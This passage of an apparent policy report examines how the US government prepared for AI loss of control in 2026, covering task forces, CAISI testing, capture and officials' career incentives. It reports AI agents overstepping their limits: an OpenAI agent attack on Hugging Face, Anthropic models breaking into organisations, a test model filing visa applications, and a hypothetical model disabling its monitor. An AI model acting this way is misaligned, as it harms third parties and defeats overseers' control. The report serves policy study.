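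The Super Intelligence Force, which has seats for the intelligence chief and the Pentagon, had now put control of AI models on its agenda. Its first case was also close to the subject, since it concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. The choice of author for the risk report is less encouraging, because he is presumably David Sacks, who had dismissed Coxon's warnings a month earlier. *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, spells his name "David Sachs".

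Clayton, the intelligence chief, spent much of his CNBC interview the next day on espionage. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable countries the United States had to stay ahead of. He also said that AI "amplifies" existing cybersecurity risks and that the government was hardening its systems against "nefarious actors", as Frudd reported for The Epoch Times. The timing partly explains the focus on espionage. Three days earlier, prosecutors had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in the company's offices, and the interviewer asked about spying. Clayton also discussed the force's committees and its dealings with the laboratories. But he said little about an agent that escapes from an American company's test, which is neither a spy nor a foreign competitor.

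Scott Kupor, the personnel chief, came closer to the sceptical official's argument in an interview on 12 October. He acknowledged concerns about controlling more capable systems but expected safeguards to develop alongside them. He wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself. But he argued that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His argument against a slowdown does not explain why a government that keeps racing should have no plan for accidents.

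The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's founding memorandum, which directs it to target misuse by foreign states, transnational criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A company whose agents broke into someone else's computers might fall into the last group. But most of the tasks in the memorandum concern investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits, which need someone to hold responsible.

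### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. They did so after a real incident, though not a disastrous one. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise had wished that Washington and Beijing had arranged a similar back channel before the simulated crisis.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the dialogue's most prominent American spokesman, said on 10 November that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials were describing AI as at least partly a shared hazard while still competing with China over it.

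Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had urged both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, which came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips.

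The promise to keep humans in military decisions, like the bills in Congress on nuclear launch, does not address an agent that acts without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did. Neither government has explained how the other could verify that it is keeping the promise. The incident channel is more relevant to loss of control, but a government can warn its rival only about an incident it has noticed. In July, OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents.

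In Shenzhen, Trump still rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, but he conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The concession may be less of a change than it sounds, because his claim in September to have no concerns at all was about extinction, a narrower question.

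Official language shifted most clearly on 3 December, when the White House set deadlines for the companies that had signed the accord. By the end of the year, the companies are to announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models, so that the models do not gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase fairly describes what happened in July, and it treats the problem as one of alignment, which the Pentagon's January strategy had ranked as a lesser problem than delay. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January.

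One real case therefore changed the American government's preparations more than its priorities. In June, officials had no dedicated system for receiving a laboratory's warning. By October, they were building one and had agreed to share serious warnings with Beijing. But they still ranked staying ahead of China first, and had announced no procedure for containing an agent that its developer could not stop. The new arrangements may also be temporary, because the Super Intelligence Force's charter expires on 12 February 2027 unless it is renewed.

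## Dependence on AI companies for technical understanding

The early-warning system that the US government began to build in October 2026 will work only if AI companies notice their own failures and report them. Officials also rely on the companies for most of what they know about frontier AI. The companies hold the models, the computers that run them and the logs of what went wrong, and they employ most of the people who can interpret those logs. The government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, but it does not build frontier AI.

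Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know whether a new model has ever tried to switch off the software that monitors it. She can't find out by using the public version, because any attempts probably happened during training or internal tests. She needs an unrestricted copy of the model, a lot of computing power, the logs, and a specialist who can tell an attempt from a malfunction. Without these, she learns only what the company chooses to disclose in a briefing, in the system card (the safety report published with a model), or to government testers who have an agreement with the company.

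Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal engineers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set standards. No standard process exists for testing how AI agents behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so she has to examine every step.

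Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president who helped the Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office, said in a RAND interview that many people in national security were not up to speed on where AI might be going. He added that the technologists who sound the alarm are "a little out of their depth" on what it means for national security. A briefing from an AI lab can teach officials about the technology, but it can also pass on the lab's misunderstandings about national security.

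### What CAISI and UK AISI can do on their own

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the legal power to make a company hand over a model or fix a fault. Both depend on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all the major American laboratories were taking part.

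The terms give CAISI fairly broad access. It can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see capabilities that safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI's core work is assessing cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. These are mainly risks of misuse, although a model that hacks well would also be harder to contain.

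CAISI has little money for this. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the total for the year to about $15 million. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and Associated Press puts it at about eight times, apparently without counting the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. The Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is 4,600 times CAISI's regular budget.

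Some in Washington want to narrow the gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, and he thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. At a hearing in July, he called the OpenAI incident a "loss of control" and cited it as a reason to hurry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money, partly because the specialists it needs can earn far more in industry.

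More findings from UK AISI are public than from CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. In both cases British testers had presumably told their government about flaws that the developer had missed. No comparable American example is public. CAISI's announcement in May mentioned no flaw that a developer had overlooked, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. CAISI may have found serious problems and reported them privately, but outsiders, including most members of Congress, cannot check.

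Test results also have to reach someone who can act on them. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it in June. Although CAISI is part of that department, Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

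The administration has also had difficulty finding a director for CAISI. In April it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country for the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Few people can evaluate frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them, so an administration that rules out people with that experience will have trouble recruiting anyone who understands the subject.

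By the autumn CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three of its senior officials to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Either could happen, because CAISI has no legal powers and its influence depends on the officials it reports to.

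John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute was harsher, writing in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and "no institution built to do either". This understates the ability of CAISI's technical staff, whom even CAISI's critics rate highly, but describes their position in government well.

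### How agencies see models before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route, led by security agencies. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

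The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The arrangement has two further weaknesses as protection against loss of control. The benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to exceed its instructions. The 30 days come at the end of development, when a company may already have been running the model internally for months. The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal testing, which a review before release would not have covered.

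Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, but the administration had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Croatian site tportal, in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing in August. Both accounts could be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. Either way, three of the companies under review had a chance to shape the unpublished rules.

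### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. With AI, critics worry more about selective information than about bribes. A company can brief officials truthfully on a model's skill at finding software flaws and on the progress of Chinese competitors, but leave out how often its own AI agents exceeded their permissions. After a year of such briefings, officials would know much more about China than about loss of control.

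Senior officials have said they prefer this kind of contact to regulation. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told a conference in August that conversations with AI executives would do more than rules to prevent a crisis, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He said the government would not let a company build a "Terminator factory", but declined to explain how it would stop one. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, also expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Federal Reserve examiners can demand a bank's records, while CAISI can only ask AI companies for theirs.

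Companies have also used rivalry with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes submissions that OpenAI and Google made to the US government in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would reduce.

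The belief amounts to a claim about two quantities. Let v be the security value of a month's lead over a rival, r the amount by which a month-long review lowers the probability of a disaster, and L the harm the disaster would do. The review is worth its delay when

r × L > v

If a safety review lowers the chance of a $30 billion event by half a percentage point, it is worth $150 million, and skipping it makes sense only if a month's lead is worth more than that to the country. Supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice have to believe that the lead is worth more than the review for any plausible reduction in risk. A company will tend to overestimate the lead's value to the country, because launching a month earlier also brings the company revenue, which is not a security benefit. Officials who rely on companies' estimates of that value may therefore underrate safety tests even if they judge the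 danger correctly.

Abiri argues that v is small because leads do not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation, and that racing without safeguards leads states to deploy systems they cannot control. The first argument is the strongest, but a small gap on benchmarks could still matter in a contest between hackers. A hawkish official could also treat China's progress as a reason to hurry. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Abiri accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, but other scholars he cites, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), challenge the arms-race narrative.

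The best evidence of capture is Trump's postponement of an earlier version of the June order in May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American development and give China the lead. The order Trump signed 12 days later allowed 30 days for review instead of 90 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

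*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently helped to trigger the June restriction on Anthropic's models. If so, the government had again acted on information from a company, and the restriction is weaker evidence against capture than it might seem, even though it hurt one of the industry's leading companies.

Trump's own dislike of regulation is another, simpler explanation for both episodes. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation", and if so, lobbyists didn't need to persuade him. When companies tell officials what the officials already believe, outsiders can't easily tell whether the briefing made any difference. A better test of capture is what officials do when companies tell them something unwelcome.

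### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. The dispute also concerned domestic surveillance, according to a Persuasion interview with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave government agencies six months to phase out its tools. Anthropic's relations with Washington were still hostile in early May, when Tom's Hardware reported that a federal judge had called the designation "Orwellian" and that two lawsuits were unresolved.

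The dispute shows that the government depends on AI companies more for their technical knowledge than for their products. The Pentagon would probably not have declared Anthropic a risk if it could not manage without Claude, though the six-month phase-out suggests that it could not drop the product immediately. OpenAI, Google and xAI all sell alternatives, and a ministry can replace a supplier of AI tools within months. But none of these companies can tell the Pentagon what happened in Anthropic's internal tests, because only the company that built a model has the full record of how it behaved in development.

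Anthropic depends on the government in turn. Officials could label it a risk, end its contracts and, as they showed in June, restrict who may use its products. That might make a company hesitate to volunteer bad news about its models. There is little sign that Anthropic held back, since it renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI during the dispute and disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations. Smaller companies with less money for lawyers may be more cautious.

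The dispute was about what people may do with a system that obeys them, so it offers little direct evidence of how seriously the Pentagon takes loss of control. It does show how the department reacted when a supplier insisted on keeping a safeguard.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 the heads of some leading laboratories asked for the opposite of what the industry had wanted in May. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its competitors. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept outside evaluators too.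 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is unusual for a company that CAISI tests.

Not every company agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. But the change of message from Anthropic and OpenAI hardly affected policy on the pace of development, which suggests that officials had not merely been repeating what the industry told them.

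Trump's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with executives from six technology companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of protection. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and the other two layers are oversight by outside auditors and by the company's board. The first layer addresses loss of control quite directly, but the accord is voluntary, and none of its layers concerns the pace of development.

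Under the accord, the government relies on the companies to write the rules, apply them and pay for the checks. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". In early November his administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance, and the Associated Press noted that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or use none at all. The White House set deadlines in December but attached no penalties to them.

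The AI companies got less from the government than they needed. They could begin admitting evaluators on their own, but they could not safely arrange a common slowdown without official support. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law.

Officials may not have believed the warnings, because an AI company can gain from talk of catastrophe whether or not the danger is real. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported that some sceptics think such talk leads to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. In the same programme, Yann LeCun called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. An official who shares this suspicion will read Amodei's essay as lobbying. The suspicion is harder to sustain when a company acts on a warning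 in a way that harms its own business. In August, OpenAI's engineers said that their company was slowing its testing to prevent another escape, which delays its products whether or not it wins any favourable rules.

Another possibility is that officials accept from companies only what fits their existing priorities. Trump's responses in May and September support this reading. In May, companies that feared a slower pace had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and Trump called off a ceremony within hours of hearing their concerns. In September, two companies asked for a slower pace, which was less obviously in their commercial interest, and Trump didn't act on the request. If he had simply distrusted interested sources, he should have been suspicious both times.

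The comparison is imperfect. In May, Sacks, a trusted former adviser, asked Trump to leave things as they were. The September request was far more demanding, and it came first from a company his administration had been fighting since the winter. A reasonable official would want better evidence before agreeing to it. Frazier and Rozenshtein also report that a faction within the administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the May order signed. Even so, selective listening explains the events of 2026 better than general distrust does. Most of this evidence concerns the White House, and defence and intelligence officials may have weighed the companies' warnings differently in private.

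Britain depends on the same companies and has less power over them, because most of them are American. Yet the head of MI5 has publicly warned about AI that evades human control, and the British government gives its AI testers several times as much funding as the American government gives CAISI. Relying on companies for information therefore does not by itself make a government discount the risk. British officials may also find the companies' warnings easier to accept because Britain is not competing with China to lead in AI, and so has less to lose from slower development.

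## Blame and career incentives that favour hawkishness

According to the career argument, an official can fully believe the laboratories' warnings and still discount the risk of losing control of AI, because she expects letting a rival get ahead to hurt her career more than a shared disaster would. If she holds back an AI system for more tests and China then fields a better one, critics will blame her. If she rushes the system into service and it contributes to a disaster that harms many countries, she will share the blame with the company that built it, the officers who used it and perhaps a foreign government. Officials therefore practise blame avoidance, which means choosing the option for which others are least likely to hold them responsible if things go wrong, and that option is usually to move quickly.

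### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that caution carries a 20 per cent chance of falling behind a rival, which would do 10 units of harm to the country, and that speed carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, which would do 100 units. To keep things simple, caution never leads to a disaster and speed never leaves the country behind. The country's expected losses are

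caution: 0.20 × 10 = 2

speed: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The country should therefore choose caution. The official's own loss is the end of her career, which counts as 1 whatever the cause. Investigators would trace responsibility to her 80 per cent of the time if the country fell behind, but only 30 per cent of the time after a disaster. Her expected penalties are

caution: 0.20 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.16

speed: 0.05 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.015

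Acting cautiously is more than ten times as dangerous to her career as moving fast, even though moving fast would do the country two and a half times as much harm.

She would favour speed even if investigators always found the person responsible, because her expected penalties would then be 0.20 for caution and 0.05 for speed. The disaster does ten times as much harm as falling behind, but the penalty for being blamed is the same for both, the loss of her career. With the original tracing rates, she would choose caution only if she thought speed carried more than a 53 per cent chance of disaster.

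Some of these assumptions are open to challenge. After a disaster, investigators would easily find an order like the Pentagon's January strategy, which told staff to accept the risks of imperfect alignment. But such an order would direct blame to the secretary who issued it and protect the subordinates who obeyed. The assumption that the official's penalty is capped also makes little sense for a Strict loss of control, which might kill her and her family. The example fits a Bounded event better, because the people responsible would probably survive to face an inquiry.

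The example also assumes that the official cares only about her own losses. If she cares about the country's losses too, she will choose caution as long as she considers the disaster at least five times as bad as the end of her career, and most people presumably would consider it that bad. But a single official rarely decides a country's AI policy. If her choice shifts the country's risks by only a tenth as much, and the blame stays the same, she has to consider the disaster about 48 times as bad before she will choose caution. The career argument therefore applies better to the many officials who each make a small decision than to a president.

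### How officials avoid blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" that makes them more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing the buck. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) extend this reasoning to other officeholders, who also have careers in public service to protect. If a defence ministry leaves the risk of losing control of AI to civilian testers, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it is dividing the work sensibly or passing the buck.

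Falling behind a rival and suffering a disaster are both losses, so whether Weaver's theory favours hawks depends on which loss people notice and can blame on someone. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen. When they gave elected officials performance data, the officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only if the data showed poor results. The Pentagon's monthly reports on its main AI projects would show a delay as a poor result, but not a system that is hard to shut down.

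The timing of blame also matters. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* describes how Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, advised Richard Nixon in 1971 to postpone the withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come too late to affect the next election. Similarly, an official who rushes an AI agent into service this year may have changed jobs by the time it fails, whereas a missed deadline counts against her within months.

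### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials were blamed for a supposed lag behind the Soviet Union in missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and American analysts soon estimated that it could field hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the missiles the United States would build to catch up. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Dwight Eisenhower, the outgoing president, doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he did not want to reveal what the photographs showed.

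In September 1961, with better satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration still expanded the American missile force, and by 1967, under Lyndon Johnson, the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Eisenhower's administration had taken the blame for a lag that did not exist, and the people who had exaggerated it paid little for their mistake. Kennedy won the presidency. Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who had pressed the claim in the Senate, stayed there until 1976. The episode suggests that the worked example understates the danger of caution to an official's career. Suppose that when the country has not fallen behind, critics blame the cautious official for an imaginary lag a quarter of the time. Her expected penalty for caution rises to

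0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.36

It is much harder to end someone's career over a disaster that has not happened.

The missile gap is weaker evidence about motives. Analysts in the late 1950s had photographs of only a small part of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, so an honest analyst could have overestimated them. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could be credited with his victory.

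### Voters and political elites

Kennedy may still have been right that toughness wins votes. Friedman (2022) found in American election surveys that candidates with hawkish positions had an advantage, even after he controlled for party, ideology and whether voters shared those positions. Voters took hawkishness as a sign of strong leadership, though not of decency or compassion. In a separate experiment he confirmed that hawkish positions made candidates seem stronger.

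Hawks also have more freedom to make peace, as in the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. In one of the survey experiments testing this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) told 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Some respondents learned that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were. Mattes and Weeks (2018) reported in an article for general readers that withdrawing raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points but of the hawk by only 12. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost it.

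A president with a hawkish reputation therefore takes less political risk by cooperating with China on AI than his officials take by suggesting it. Trump's agreement with Xi Jinping on an incident channel fits this pattern, though one agreement is weak evidence. The experiment also concerned a concession to a rival. Voters might judge a safety test at an American laboratory quite differently, at least until someone described the test as helping China.

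Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist, thinks scholars have paid too much attention to voters. In *The Insiders' Game* (2024) she argues that presidents deciding on war mainly have to satisfy other elites, such as legislators, generals and cabinet members, who can damage a president by airing their objections. Dovish presidents fear that hawks in this group will call them weak. To keep the hawks' support, they may start or continue a war they have doubts about. Trager similarly finds that Democratic presidents sometimes have an incentive to fight wars they will not win.

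Saunders's argument seems to fit AI policy better than an argument about elections does. Trump called off the signing of his executive order in May 2026 after a call from David Sacks, when few voters had heard of the order. But Trump is hardly a dove, and Saunders wrote about war, so applying her theory here extends it.

### Advice that leans towards hawks

Officials may make hawkish choices without thinking about their careers. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), Kahneman and Renshon reviewed predictable errors of judgement that psychologists had found in experiments and concluded that almost all of these errors favour hawks in a conflict.

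One of the seven biases they discuss is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Readers assumed that the writers meant what they wrote, even after learning that the writers had not chosen their positions. An American analyst could make the same mistake about a Chinese laboratory that cuts short its safety tests, attributing its haste to an ambition to dominate when the laboratory was reacting to American haste.

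Another bias, reactive devaluation, leads people to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, so a Chinese plan for joint testing would start at a disadvantage. The illusion of control could affect how officials view the AI system itself. People who pressed a button to make a colour appear on a screen believed they had substantial influence over the result, even when a computer decided it. Stress makes people prefer strategies that make them feel in control, even if that control is illusory. Kahneman and Renshon do not discuss AI, but officials in a crisis might well overestimate how reliable a shutdown procedure is for the same reason.

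Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge the limits of this evidence. It comes from experiments unrelated to international conflict, and nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. They also accept that hawks are sometimes right, and wish that more politicians in the 1930s had attributed Hitler's conduct to his character.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy. This suggests that a meeting of the National Security Council may not correct its members' individual errors. The experiments covered reactive devaluation (valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it), the readiness to take bigger risks to avoid a loss, and the intentionality bias (a tendency to see harm as deliberate). The last is the most worrying for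 loss of control, because a council with this bias may treat an accident as an attack.

Kertzer et al. (2022) collected records of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,073 participants was. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, whatever the president's own leanings. This finding complicates the argument that career incentives make officials hawkish, because it suggests that advisers bring lasting dispositions to their jobs. Career incentives might still matter if presidents promote hawks and pass over doves.

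Advice also varies with an adviser's department. Robert Schub (2022) studied declassified records of Cold War crises and found that American diplomats told presidents more about an adversary's politics, while defence officials told them more about its military strength. A president who listens to both will learn much about China's intentions and capabilities. But neither department is responsible for telling him how an American company's AI system might escape human control, so he may hear little about that risk even if all his advisers are candid.

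### Pressure to sound hawkish in Washington

The best test of the career argument would be a study of which officials who handle AI won promotion and which lost influence. The closest evidence here concerns China policy. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 495 people working for or affiliated with American think tanks and similar organisations, and interviewed 55 members of the foreign policy community. Only three per cent of those surveyed were in government at the time, but 43 per cent had government experience.

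The respondents' views were milder than Washington's reputation suggests. After Cerny and Truex adjusted for the small number of Republicans in the sample, 93 per cent of those who answered anonymously opposed declaring a new cold war with China, and 78 per cent wanted to cooperate with it on issues of shared concern. But about 22 per cent of all respondents said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China, usually more confrontational ones. In the interviews and written answers, people who hoped to serve in government seemed to feel this pressure more.

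Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they promised half the respondents anonymity and asked the other half to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. Across the whole sample, being asked for a name made little difference. Among people who had reported pressure, however, those asked for their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to want it contained quickly. The differences were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

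Several interviewees described what one called "hawkflation", in which people appear more hawkish than they are. Many framed their proposals in terms of threats to make them more persuasive, without lying about their opinions. An analyst who wanted money for research on shutting down AI agents might likewise describe it as a way to stay ahead of China. She might get the money, but her superiors would have heard another argument about China instead of a warning that an American system could escape.

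These results are uncertain because only 6.3 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and those who resented the pressure may have been more willing to answer. Some people dropped out when asked for their names. Cerny and Truex expected junior staff to be the most affected, and several interviewees said they were, but the experiment did not confirm this.

Recent history gives ambitious people a reason to conform to hawkish views on China. Cerny and Truex cite McCourt's *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* (2022) for the view that Washington's turn from engagement with China to competition came partly from a struggle for status among its China experts. After Trump's election in 2016, established supporters of engagement lost influence to advisers who had been on the margins. Anyone starting a career at the time could see that supporting engagement had become bad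 for their prospects.

The pressure on officials may be more to obey than to be hawkish. After the July attack on Hugging Face, former officials said that colleagues who wanted to do more about AI safety were afraid of getting ahead of Trump. Under a president who worried about losing control of AI, the same pressure would encourage caution.

### Evidence against the career argument

Exaggerating an enemy's strength can also bring blame. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. A Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 severely criticised the agencies for overstating the threat. The commission on the attacks of September 2001 criticised them for missing a threat, so analysts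 could not assume that an alarming judgement would protect them from blame.

Senior individuals suffered less. George Tenet, who had led the CIA throughout, resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Claims about Iraq were also unusually easy to test, because American inspectors could search the country. An official who exaggerates China's progress in AI is unlikely to face such a clear test.

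Soldiers do not fit the hawkish stereotype very well either. Richard Betts found in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) that American military advisers were generally no keener than civilians to intervene abroad, although they wanted to use more force once a war had begun. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi reported that American elites who had served in the military would use force for fewer purposes than those who had not. In Cerny and Truex's survey, however, people with military experience were more confrontational towards China. These findings may be compatible, since an officer can consider China dangerous and still be reluctant to fight it. None of these studies examined whether officers want to hurry AI into service.

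China hawks have not always prospered, even under Trump. Many joined his second administration expecting it to put the Pacific first, but the political scientist Daniel Drezner writes in his newsletter that events have badly disappointed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the government repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) also describes Americans as divided over competing with China. Policy would probably be more consistent if hawkishness were always the safest career choice.

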